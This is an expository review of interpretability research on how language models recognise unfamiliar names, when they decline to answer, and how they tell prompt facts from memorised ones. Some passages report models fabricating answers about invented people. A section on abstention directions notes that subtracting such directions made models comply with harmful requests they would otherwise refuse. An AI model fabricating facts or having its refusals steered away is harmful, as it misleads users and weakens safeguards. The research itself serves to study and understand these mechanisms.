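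Spelling could explain part of this. A classifier given only short sequences of letters from the names, without any activations, reached 0.79. The real names also had articles on Polish Wikipedia, so most of them may well have appeared in the models' training data, while probably none of the invented names did. The scores could therefore reflect whether a name appeared in training, which in this dataset is almost the same as whether its bearer exists.

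To separate unfamiliarity from nonexistence, researchers need to test real things that are absent from the training text and fictional things that are common in it. Ferrando and colleagues' study included real songs released after training, and the latent for unknown names was active on more than half of their titles. If the signal reflects exposure, a well-known fictional name such as Sherlock Holmes should score as familiar, but neither of Brzezinka's studies included fictional characters.

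Another reason to expect exposure to matter more is that a model has only its training text and the prompt, so it cannot check whether someone exists. If a real person and an invented one are both absent from training and have equally plausible names, the model cannot distinguish them by name. A detector might still guess better than chance if researchers' invented names look slightly artificial, but it would then be detecting how researchers invent names.

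A model can answer a question about whether something exists without having a separate signal for existence. Jung and Gonen asked six models about made-up terms and names. The models neither denied that the thing existed nor expressed a lack of knowledge in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what the name meant. Because the names were the same, the wording of the question must have changed how the models used the information they had. Jung and Gonen also found that models treat made-up concepts much like rare real ones, and suggest using made-up concepts to study rare ones.

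### Familiar names and wrong answers

To see whether recognition predicts accuracy, Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of the 42 famous athletes. A language model judged the answers, first strictly and then by a looser standard that allowed harmless omissions and cut-off sentences. An athlete counted as correct only if all five answers passed.

| Model | Famous vs invented athletes, probe AUROC | Athletes correct, strict | Athletes correct, softer |
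|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations almost perfectly separated famous athletes from invented ones, but the model didn't consistently answer correctly about any of the famous ones. Small models often identified the person and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The strict counts are somewhat too low because answers were limited to 64 tokens, and the strict judge could fail an answer for being cut off. But accuracy also rose steeply with model size under the softer standard, so the judging doesn't explain the gap. Recognition may also improve with size in ways that this easy comparison can't show.

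Within the famous group, the same measures were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across the eight comparisons with enough right and wrong answers, the spread measures scored 0.68 to 0.78, and the probes ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 with no consistent pattern. With only 42 athletes and many layers to choose from, much of this could be chance. The 0.93, from the 11B model, is weak evidence of some information about correctness because it is only one such result among eight.

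A different measure, *semantic entropy*, compares several answers to the same question and is high when the answers differ in meaning. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. However, that test was easier than the test within the famous group, because it also included obscure and invented athletes, about whom errors are much more common.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why errors about familiar names are hard to detect. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the training text often mentions the two together. This wrong answer comes from stored associations with Obama in much the same way as a correct answer would. An answer of "Portland" for the little-known Brenda Johnston is not based on such associations.

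Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model completed 12,293 sentences of this kind. The researchers then blocked attention from the name and measured how far the predicted answer changed. They classified an error as based on associations if the answer changed more than the average for correct answers. In Llama, a probe at the name's last token distinguished the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91, but the AUROC was only 0.65 for errors based on associations. Pageviews alone scored 0.87 and 0.48, respectively.

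This result follows partly from the sorting method, which selects errors in which the name influences the answer as strongly as in correct recall. But Cheang and colleagues found that such errors are more common for more popular names. They made up 1% of answers in the least popular third of the popularity range and 14% in the most popular third. Errors of the other kind made up another 34% in the most popular third. An unfamiliarity detector would therefore miss many of the mistakes about well-known people.

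Training frequency helps to explain how a name can be familiar while facts about it are not. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 types of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For some types, a single formula approximates how the model gets from the name to the answer:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the vector at the name in a middle layer, o is the vector from which the model produces the answer, and W and b are the same for every musician. The formula was tested by using it to edit musicians' vectors, for example changing the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet".

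In OLMo models, the success of such edits correlated more strongly with how often names and answers occurred together in training (0.82) than with how often the names occurred overall (0.66). Lewandowski's name, for example, can appear in training far more often than it appears together with a particular trophy. The edits worked reliably once names and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo 7B and about 4,000 times for OLMo 1B.

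These are averages over whole types of fact, and a model can also recall facts that don't fit the formula. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo 7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time after a few examples. Yet the stars and constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average, and the edits worked in only 44% of cases.

Unfamiliarity is still related to accuracy when a model has to answer from memory. Bielik 11B's share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least popular of Brzezinka's ten bands of names to 68% in the most popular. The familiarity score also helped predict errors in Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B after Brzezinka accounted for pageviews and category. Gottesman and Geva trained a probe to predict accuracy, and its output had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the share of questions a model answered correctly about an entity. The correlation for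 pageviews was only 0.25 to 0.32, so the activations contain information beyond popularity.

An estimate of a model's average accuracy on questions about an entity does not show which answers are wrong. Gottesman and Geva give the example of a probe that estimates 55% accuracy about Napoleon without indicating whether the model knows which military academy he attended. Accuracy can also change while the probe's score barely changes. When they trained Llama 2 on text about one entity, its accuracy on some others fell sharply. For 85 of these, it dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the probe's average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. Moving the name's activations past most of the later layers restored almost all of the lost accuracy, so the model still had the information but had stopped using it.

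The evidence best supports reading a high "unknown" score as a sign that the name appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. One possible reason is that the named thing doesn't exist. The model is also likely to answer wrongly if it has to answer from memory alone. A low score is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

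## Why a model may answer although the name is unfamiliar

Suppose a user asks what year "Mirel Tovashky" turned professional, and the model's activations mark the name as unfamiliar. Whether the model declines depends on its *abstention policy*, the tendency it learned in training to decline or answer in such cases. A model may therefore fabricate a year either because its familiarity signal is wrong or because its policy doesn't respond to that signal. Researchers have found examples of both.

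### A circuit that declines by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises a detailed study of one such policy in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays. They broke the model's activations into *features*, dictionary entries much like sparse autoencoder latents, and estimated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others.

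For Batkin, the process went roughly as follows:

1. Features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features.
2. The tokens of the name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. In parallel, the word "sport" activates features that make the name of a sport more likely.
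4. The "can't answer" group has the stronger influence, so the response begins with an apology.

The first step doesn't depend on the name, and the second seems to happen for any name. The model therefore tends toward declining before it has any evidence that Batkin is unfamiliar. With Jordan, features specific to the player activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". This fits Ferrando and colleagues' suggestion that chat training connects an existing recognition signal to declining to answer.

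The researchers tested this account by strengthening or weakening groups of features:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Batkin | Weaken "unknown name" or "can't answer" | The model also makes up a sport |
| Jordan | Weaken "known answer" | The model sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
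| Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" | The model does not decline |

The last result is hard to explain, because if the "unknown name" features feed the "can't answer" group, strengthening them should have made the model decline. Perhaps the features for Jordan were still suppressing that group, but the experiment doesn't show this. The successful changes also required strengths well above the features' normal activations, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li had the same problem with the unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic also notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

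### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

This kind of policy can fail when a model recognises a person but lacks the particular fact. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

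None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question was active for Batson. When the researchers activated them, the model made up a paper, and stronger activation had a larger effect. For Karpathy, several of the same features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Substantially weakening them made the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features more active, and eventually the model declined to answer.

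Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining, even though the model had not learned the answer. With that default suppressed, what it had learned about Karpathy's field led to a plausible guess. The experiment shows that weaker recognition would have been enough to make the model decline. It doesn't prove that recognition caused the original error, and it covers only one case.

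If this account is right, this model is less likely to invent an answer about a completely new name like Tovashky than about a half-familiar one, because nothing about the new name suppresses the model's default of declining to answer. Many models don't seem to have this default, so they would lack that protection.

### Models that almost never decline

The Bielik models' activations separate famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, yet the models answer questions about both. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers, five from each of the four models for each of 126 famous, obscure and invented athletes, and had a language model classify them. It classified two answers as declining to answer, both from the 11B model, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented one. It classified one other answer as hedged and the remaining 99.88% as direct assertions, many of them about invented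 athletes.

The prompts asked for a one-sentence answer, which may discourage a model from admitting ignorance but doesn't prevent it. Given the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B, which is similar in size to Bielik, declined in all five of its answers for 7 of the 42 famous athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 24 of the 42 invented ones. The smaller Gemma 4 E4B did not decline in all five answers for any athlete. Nobody has tested whether Bielik would decline more often without the one-sentence instruction.

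Gemma 4 12B declined to answer about slightly more of the obscure athletes than the invented ones, which suggests that it declines when a name is unfamiliar rather than when the person doesn't exist. Gemma answered correctly all five times for only 7 of the 42, so the seven famous athletes are less of an anomaly than they seem.

In the later study, Brzezinka compared the largest model from each of four families on 240 real and 80 invented names, again with five answers per name. Bielik 11B, Qwen3 14B and PLLuM 12B never declined in 1,600 answers each. Gemma 4 12B declined in 533 of its 1,200 answers about real names and 246 of its 400 about invented ones. Additional training on Polish text gave PLLuM a more graded familiarity signal than the model it came from, but did not lead it to decline when the signal was weak.

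Even Gemma's policy did not follow the signal consistently. The model declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time when asked about real cities. Brzezinka suggests that it is especially cautious about biographies. The gap is unlikely to arise because its activations carry less information about cities, since famous and invented cities were among the easiest names to tell apart in the earlier study. A model with this policy could decline to answer a question about an invented tennis player but fabricate details about an invented village.

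Gemma also often answered when it lacked the facts. Its answers were mostly correct for only 13 of the 149 real entities it answered about. Its policy prevented many fabrications, but many others still occurred.

### Adjusting familiarity step by step

Differences between models can't show whether familiarity influences the decision to decline, because the models differ in many other ways. Brzezinka therefore changed the familiarity signal inside Gemma 4 12B. The direction for this came from the average activations on famous athletes minus the average on obscure and invented ones, at layer 30 of the model's 48. With d as this direction scaled to length 1, the intervention changed the residual stream h at every position in that layer to

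h′ = h + α · (‖h‖ / √3840) · d

Here 3840 is the number of values in h, so the fraction is the typical size of a single value. A positive α makes names look more familiar, and a negative α less familiar. The added vector is about 13% as long as h at α = 8 and about 39% as long at α = −24. These additions are much smaller than those of Ferrando and colleagues, though Brzezinka applied them at every token.

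In Brzezinka's experiment, the unsteered model declined to answer for 24% of the famous athletes, 81% of the obscure ones and 64% of the invented ones. These figures differ slightly from the earlier counts because they come from one answer per athlete, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. At α = 8, it never declined for any group and wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. At α = −24, it declined for every famous athlete. Between these values, the refusal rate changed steadily with α.

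Random directions of the same length never made the model decline. They garbled its text instead, and garbled every answer at the strengths where familiarity steering had its full effect. This rules out that any large enough steering vector would make the model decline, but not that another meaningful direction would, because garbled text provides little evidence of how the model decides whether to answer.

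The steering experiment also doesn't show that the signal normally present at the end of the question drives the decision, because the steering continued while the model wrote its answer. The direction came from the same athletes that Brzezinka used to test it, but this probably matters little, because directions computed from some of the athletes separated the others almost as well. More importantly, the experiment covered only one model and one kind of entity, and nobody has shown that the same method would make Bielik decline.

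### A separate signal in the late layers

Familiarity only partly explained which questions Gemma declined. A measure of familiarity in the middle layers distinguished the famous athletes the model declined to describe from the other famous athletes with an AUROC of 0.955. For obscure and invented athletes, the measure's AUROC was only about 0.6, with a margin of error that included chance. But a probe on the late layers predicted which of these unfamiliar names the model would decline to describe, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98.

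Brzezinka therefore computed a second direction at layer 44, using only the unfamiliar athletes, by subtracting the average activation when the model answered from the average when it declined. The cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.14. This measure is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The value is further from 0 than random pairs would normally show, but it should be close to −1 if declining were simply the opposite of familiarity.

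With steering along the late direction away from declining, at α = −12, the model declined for 36% of unfamiliar athletes instead of 73%. Steering toward declining raised this share by only 5 to 7 percentage points, although there was limited room for an increase. Steering with the late direction had no effect for famous athletes, whereas steering with the familiarity direction could make the model decline for all of them.

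Brzezinka had expected the familiarity direction to have little influence among unfamiliar names, because it barely predicted which of them the model would decline. The steering results contradicted this. All these names may already look unfamiliar enough to trigger the policy, so the small differences between them hardly matter, while a large change still does. The late signal may then reflect other influences, such as the type of question or how easily the model can produce a plausible answer.

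### Ignorance, ambiguity and harmful requests

Models also decline to answer when a question is ambiguous or an answer may be dangerous. If these cases and unfamiliar names all used the same internal direction, a signal in favour of declining would be weak evidence that a name was new. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares the three cases in Qwen3-4B and a small Llama model.

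They built pairs of prompts that differ only in the part that should make a model decline. To represent ignorance, they replaced a real entity with a fictional one of the same type, so that "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" became "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" Another language model made the replacements and checked that the new entities did not exist. To represent ambiguity, they removed an identifying detail, such as the year from a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale*, or used a name with several meanings instead. To represent harm, they paired harmful instructions with harmless ones of the same form.

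For each case, they computed the direction

r = (x̄⁺ − x̄⁻) / ‖x̄⁺ − x̄⁻‖

where x̄⁺ is the average activation at the last token of the prompts that should make the model decline, and x̄⁻ is the average for their counterparts. Each direction came from 64 pairs, and the researchers tested it on 128 others. Adding a direction in Qwen's middle layers made the model decline more often where there was room for an increase, and subtracting it made the model decline less often. The effects were smaller when they computed the directions from unrelated collections of prompts. This is a good reason for matching the pairs, because an average difference between unrelated collections also includes differences in topic and style.

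The directions were mostly distinct. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between ignorance and harm, 0.16 between ignorance and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Random directions in this model typically have cosine similarities within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real, but it is small. At a cosine of 0.19, only about 4% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

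Steering a model along the direction for one kind of declining could also affect the other kinds. The researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton, a made-up character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model had noted in its written reasoning that it did not recall the character. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an invented actress. The ambiguity direction influenced how often the model declined for lack of knowledge but not how often it refused harmful requests, while each of the other two directions influenced all three kinds of declining.

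The meaning of the direction for ignorance is less clear. The researchers sorted their prompts by whether the entity was fictional, not by whether the model declined to answer, so the direction could largely encode that a name is unfamiliar. In Brzezinka's experiments, that signal was distinct from the late signal for declining. The direction also can't separate unfamiliarity from nonexistence, because every replacement was both unfamiliar and fictional.

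### Why estimates of the overlap differ

Two other studies found more overlap between ignorance and refusal of harmful requests. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of four prompts on the same topic. One prompt might ask how to find an invented person's phone number and another for a real person's private number, while the other two were similar requests that a model should answer. They kept only the 213 sets on which all six of their models declined the first two prompts and answered the others, so their directions are more closely tied to actual behaviour.

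Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction common to three kinds of unanswerable question: questions whose answer is missing from a given passage, mathematics problems with no solution, and questions with a false premise. The directions for the three kinds had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.57 with one another. The researchers then found the single direction that best fits all three. Adding it made the models decline 88% to 93% of the general-knowledge questions they had been answering, although no general-knowledge questions were used to find the direction.

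| Study | Prompts standing for ignorance | Cosine with refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Questions about fictional entities | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Missing evidence, unsolvable problems and false premises | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Son and colleagues | Requests about invented or unverifiable things, on sensitive topics | 0.70 to 0.79 |

Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the spread. A model might decline to help find an invented person's phone number partly because of privacy, which would make the response more like a safety refusal. Factual questions about fictional novels have little in common with harmful instructions. The choice of layer also matters, since Son and colleagues report the layer where the two directions agree most, while Itai and colleagues chose the layers where steering worked best.

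Despite this overlap, refusing harmful requests and declining for lack of knowledge were not interchangeable. Son and colleagues trained a probe to recognise refusals of harmful requests, and it also recognised declining for lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on declining for lack of knowledge recognised refusals of harmful requests with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The differences were clearest in the later layers. The researchers propose that a shared mechanism first determines that the model will decline, and that the model then represents the specific reason. Brzezinka's study did not include harmful requests, so the late signal it found could belong to either stage.

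The two directions also produced different wording. Lim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). With the abstention direction added, the model denied any record of such a person. With the direction for harmful requests added instead, it replied that it couldn't provide information on that. Subtracting the abstention direction made the models comply with many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused.

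Pushing a model towards declining can therefore replace one kind of falsehood with another. In another example, the researchers gave Llama a passage about a computer network called the vBNS and asked what the network had installed in 1999, which the passage stated. When they added the direction derived from questions with false premises, the model replied that the network did not seem to exist.

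## What happens when the prompt itself describes the unknown entity

Most experiments on familiarity use questions without any context, such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" In everyday prompts, a new name usually comes with some facts. If a prompt says that Mirel Tovashky lives in Lyon, a model can answer "Lyon" when asked where she lives. Either the description makes her name look more familiar to the model, or the model answers even though the name still looks unfamiliar.

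### Three possible explanations

- *Fading*: the facts in the prompt make the name look more familiar, so the unfamiliarity signal weakens.
- *Override*: the signal stays strong, but the answer the model has retrieved outweighs it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, a strong candidate such as "Lyon" might suppress the default of declining.
- *Separate signals*: the model represents "known from training" and "answerable from this prompt" in different directions, and whether it declines depends on both.

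The table shows what each explanation predicts for the activations.

| Explanation | First mention | Later mention | End of the question about her city | End of the question about the year she turned professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | Unfamiliar | More familiar | More familiar | More familiar |
| Override | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar, with a strong candidate answer | Unfamiliar, with no strong candidate |
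| Separate signals | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar but answerable | Unfamiliar and not answerable |

The predictions agree for the first mention because "Tovashky" comes before "Lyon". If the prompt began "A tennis player from Lyon is called Mirel Tovashky", fading could already appear at the name.

If a short description makes the name look familiar, as the fading explanation implies, the model should also become more likely to invent the year she turned professional. The override and separate-signal explanations do not predict this. These two are hard to distinguish because both leave the familiarity signal unchanged. But a separate answerability signal should take much the same form for questions about homes, dates and professions, whereas an override could come from the retrieved answer itself and so differ between questions.

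### An experiment that would decide

No published study seems to have measured a recognition latent or a familiarity probe on the same name with and without a description. Brzezinka used only bare questions in both studies. The missing experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose novel, rare and famous names with the same number of tokens, and train a familiarity probe on bare questions about other names.
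2. Put each name in four prompts: a bare question, a question after sentences that repeat the name without giving facts, a question after a description that contains the answer, and a question after an equally long description that does not.
3. Read the familiarity probe at every mention and at the end of the question. At the end of the question, also read a probe for whether the text contains the answer.
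4. Copy the familiarity component from the end of the bare question into the same position after the description. Under fading, this should make the model decline more often. Under the other explanations, the component is already high, so little should change.

A probe trained on short prompts may give different scores on long ones for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Famous names can correct for this:

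Δ = (u₁ − u₀) − (f₁ − f₀)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the average unfamiliarity scores of novel names without and with a description, and f₀ and f₁ are the corresponding scores for famous names. Suppose the score falls from 6 to 3 for novel names and from −4 to −5 for famous ones. Then Δ = −3 − (−1) = −2, so the longer prompt accounts for one point of the three-point drop in the novel names' score, and fading accounts for the other two. A Δ near zero would be evidence against fading.

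The edit in step 4 should not change the answerability signal. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) describes a suitable precaution. It compares requests that a model answers from its weights, such as naming Kenya's continent, with requests for arbitrary labels supplied in the prompt, such as "Kenya = dax". It takes the candidate direction for each kind of request and removes first the part that represents the continents, then the part shared with the other candidate.

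### Signals that the text contains the answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. When they asked a 52-billion-parameter model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the estimate was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%, with no further training. Across a large set of trivia questions, adding a relevant article also raised the average estimate, and shorter articles raised it more. For mathematics questions, hints taken from unrelated problems lowered the estimate, so extra text alone does not explain the increase.

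This shows that an estimate learned from questions about stored knowledge can also respond to facts in the prompt. It doesn't show whether any name came to look more familiar, and the increase is consistent with all three explanations.

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for a signal inside the model that a passage lacks the answer to a question. At many layers and positions, they computed the difference between the model's average activations on unanswerable and answerable questions. They kept the direction that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable" when added to the activations. In both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the best layers were near the middle.

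One of their four collections, RepLiQA, consists of passages that people wrote about topics not found on the web, so models have to answer from the text. This is close to the situation with Tovashky. Directions from one collection worked fairly well on the others, where the share of unanswerable questions they detected fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for an ordinary trained classifier. Adding the direction at double strength made the models decline 95.2% of answerable questions, and subtracting it made them decline only 19.4% of unanswerable ones. Models therefore have a signal for "the answer is not here" that can control whether they decline, although Lavi and colleagues did not measure how familiar the names were.

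Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, come closest to comparing a model's signal that a name is familiar with its signal that the prompt contains the answer. They trained linear probes on Gemma 2 to tell whether a passage answers a question, with an accuracy of 85% to 90%. They then tested the probes on prompts that mention an article about an actor, call the person great and ask for their age. The name was either a celebrity's, such as Gerard Butler, or a random combination of first and last names, such as Tania Scott. The probes did badly on these prompts, and in layer 20 they did worse than on any other test. Yet the same layer contained sparse autoencoder latents that separated celebrities from invented names well. Different latents best predicted whether a passage held the answer.

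This result favours separate signals, but the probes also transferred poorly between some collections of passages, so their failure on celebrities could partly reflect a change of format. A few latents in layer 31 that were chosen using passages did work for celebrities, however, which suggests that later layers may combine the two kinds of information.

The override explanation requires a strong unfamiliarity signal that does not make the model decline to answer, and Galeone and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 2B. The average difference between activations on invented and real entities gave a direction that separated the two groups perfectly. This direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.06 with one that promotes refusals, and adding it made the model fabricate more often. But the prompts were bare questions, so the experiment did not test whether a description of the entity overrides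 the signal. The separate-signals explanation is still better supported, mainly because Lavi and colleagues showed that answerability has its own direction, which works across topics.

### Probes for the source of an answer

*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) examines whether a model's activations show if an answer came from the prompt or from training. Its prompts contradict something the model has learned and then ask about it, so the answer shows which source the model used. A probe trained on activations from these prompts may learn how models handle contradictions rather than where answers come from.

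Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided contradictions. They picked out names in Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could produce each name without the passage. They counted a name as known if the model produced it in response to any of three prompts. They deleted every mention of a known name, so that the model had to recall it. They left unknown names in the text and deleted a different name, so that both kinds of passage had a deletion. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The country is called", and they recorded the activations at the first token of the model's answer.

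The table gives the results of a linear probe across Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. F1 is an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and here weights both sources equally.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New passages built the same way | F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Passages with answers the model could not recall | 92% to 99.6% attributed to the prompt |
| Questions with no passage | 96% to 99.6% attributed to memory |
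| Known facts with an unrelated passage | 92% attributed to memory |
| Known facts with a passage that also contains them | 87% attributed to the prompt |
| The answer's words in an unrelated passage | 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5 |
| Prompts that contradict the model's memory | F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |

Classifiers that used only the wording of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so the probe must be using more than vocabulary. The results on unrelated passages show that it doesn't simply detect whether the prompt contains a passage, but the fall to 0.72 shows that it partly responds to repeated words. Although Brink and colleagues had not trained their probe on any contradictions, on the contradictory prompts it outscored the 2024 probe, which reached 0.64 to 0.76.

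"Known" and "unknown" here describe the answer, not the person or thing the question is about. For Tovashky, the answer is "Lyon", a city every model has learned about, and only its link to her is new. An "unknown" name in this study may also be one the model learned well but couldn't produce from the cue. The probe can therefore help check that "Lyon" came from the prompt, but it can't show whether the model still represented "Tovashky" as unfamiliar when it answered.

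Using the wrong source also raised the error rate, by up to about 70% when the model relied on a misleading passage instead of its memory and by about 30% when it relied on memory instead of the passage.

A single scale from "memory" to "prompt" cannot distinguish a question whose answer is in both sources from one whose answer is in neither. Suppose each source counts as 1 if it supplies the answer and 0 if it does not, and the score is the prompt's value minus memory's. The question about Tovashky's city, whose answer is only in the prompt, scores 1 − 0 = 1. A question about Serena Williams whose answer is in both scores 1 − 1 = 0. The question about the year Tovashky turned professional, whose answer is in neither, gets the same score, 0 − 0 = 0, although the model should answer the question about Williams and decline the one about Tovashky.

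Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, instead used two perpendicular directions, one for the prompt and one for the model's memory. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this separated the two sources' contributions, which a single direction could not do. Fabricated explanations lay strongly along the memory direction, while explanations faithful to the prompt were more balanced between the two. However, Islam and colleagues divide each contribution by the sum of both, so their scores measure each source's relative share and would not show when neither source has the answer.

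### How models report their sources

A user could also ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (October 2026) studied how four OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters report the source of an answer. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then reported "context" or "knowledge". If the document said the capital was Tokyo, the model answered "Tokyo" and reported "context". If the document was about snow, it answered "Paris" and reported "knowledge".

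A model might report the source of its answer by checking the document again, by comparing the answer with its memory, or by using information stored when it answered. To find out, the researchers edited the stored keys and values that later tokens attend to, after the answer but before the question about its source. Removing or replacing the document never changed a report, even though the models could quote the new document. The researchers then copied in the keys and values of the question and answer from a run with a different document but identical wording. Every report changed to match the run that the copied keys and values came from.

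Copying only the part for the question changed most reports in the two smaller models, but worked in only one direction in each of the larger models. Some information about the source can therefore already be present at the question, before the model answers. The separate-signals explanation predicts an answerability signal there.

Afendulev and colleagues also found directions in the stored values that control the report. They computed these directions from runs with supporting and irrelevant documents, and tested them on other types of fact. Steering along them reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports in the two smaller models, compared with at most 1.1% for random directions. Applying the same directions while the model was answering often changed the source of the answer too. Steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's answer to the remembered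 one, even though the instructions were to use the document.

The reports thus depend on the earlier computation, but they may still be inaccurate. The trace might show that the document contained an answer rather than that the model used it, and Afendulev and colleagues could not tell which. They also kept only runs where the answer and the report were as expected, and they tested only facts the model already knew. With an invented person, a report of "context" would be easy to verify, because "Lyon" could come only from the document. A year the model made up would be a harder test, because it would come from neither the document nor a stored fact about her.

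### When the prompt contradicts memory

Studies disagree widely on whether models follow a document that contradicts what they learned. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that these studies tested different situations, and tests the situations separately using 450 factual questions and five recent models. When a false sentence came directly before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered first and then received the same sentence as a new source, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

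A subject's popularity mattered mainly after a model had committed to an answer. Then, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the least popular subjects but 53.8% of the most popular. The other four models showed the same tendency. The instructions had an even larger effect. All five models almost always followed the sentence when told to use only the document, but did so 6% to 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

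A model should readily use a description of Tovashky in the prompt, because it has no stored answer that conflicts with it. It might be less likely to do so if it has already made up a home city for her earlier in the conversation. The results for unpopular subjects suggest that it would usually still switch to the city in the description, but the experiment did not include invented people.

Some neurons in a model's last layer may help limit copying from the prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, studied *entropy neurons*, which change how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words but have little effect on their ranking. They gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and replaced each of these neurons' activations with its average. In Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, doing this to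 12 entropy neurons changed whether the answer came from the prompt or from training more than doing it to almost any of 100 random sets of neurons. Most of the changes were towards the prompt.

The effect was small, however. Of the answers that had come from memory, 0.4% switched to the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Of the answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3%. Entropy neurons may therefore reduce copying slightly, but in most cases they don't determine whether the answer comes from the prompt or from memory.

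### A famous name with a new bearer

A prompt can also describe an unknown person with a familiar name, such as a plumber called Michael Jordan. If a user asks for his trade, the prompt contains the answer, but "plumber" has to compete with "basketball", which the model associates with the name. If a user asks which university he attended, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model should decline. But unlike an unknown name, a familiar one could suppress the model's default of declining and also lead it to answer with the University of North Carolina, where the basketball player studied.

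Research on conflicting facts covers only part of this case. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how easily a prompt can change a model's answers about an entity. They compare "Harry hugged Voldemort", where a model has a strong prior view of how friendly the two are, with "Susie hugged Alia", where it has to rely on the sentence. Their *susceptibility score* is

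χ = H(A) − H(A | C)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty in the model's answers pooled across many possible contexts, and H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the context is fixed. Suppose half the contexts place a person in Lyon and half in Oslo. If the model always follows the context, its answers are evenly split overall but certain within each context, so χ is one bit. If it gives the same answer in every context, χ is zero.

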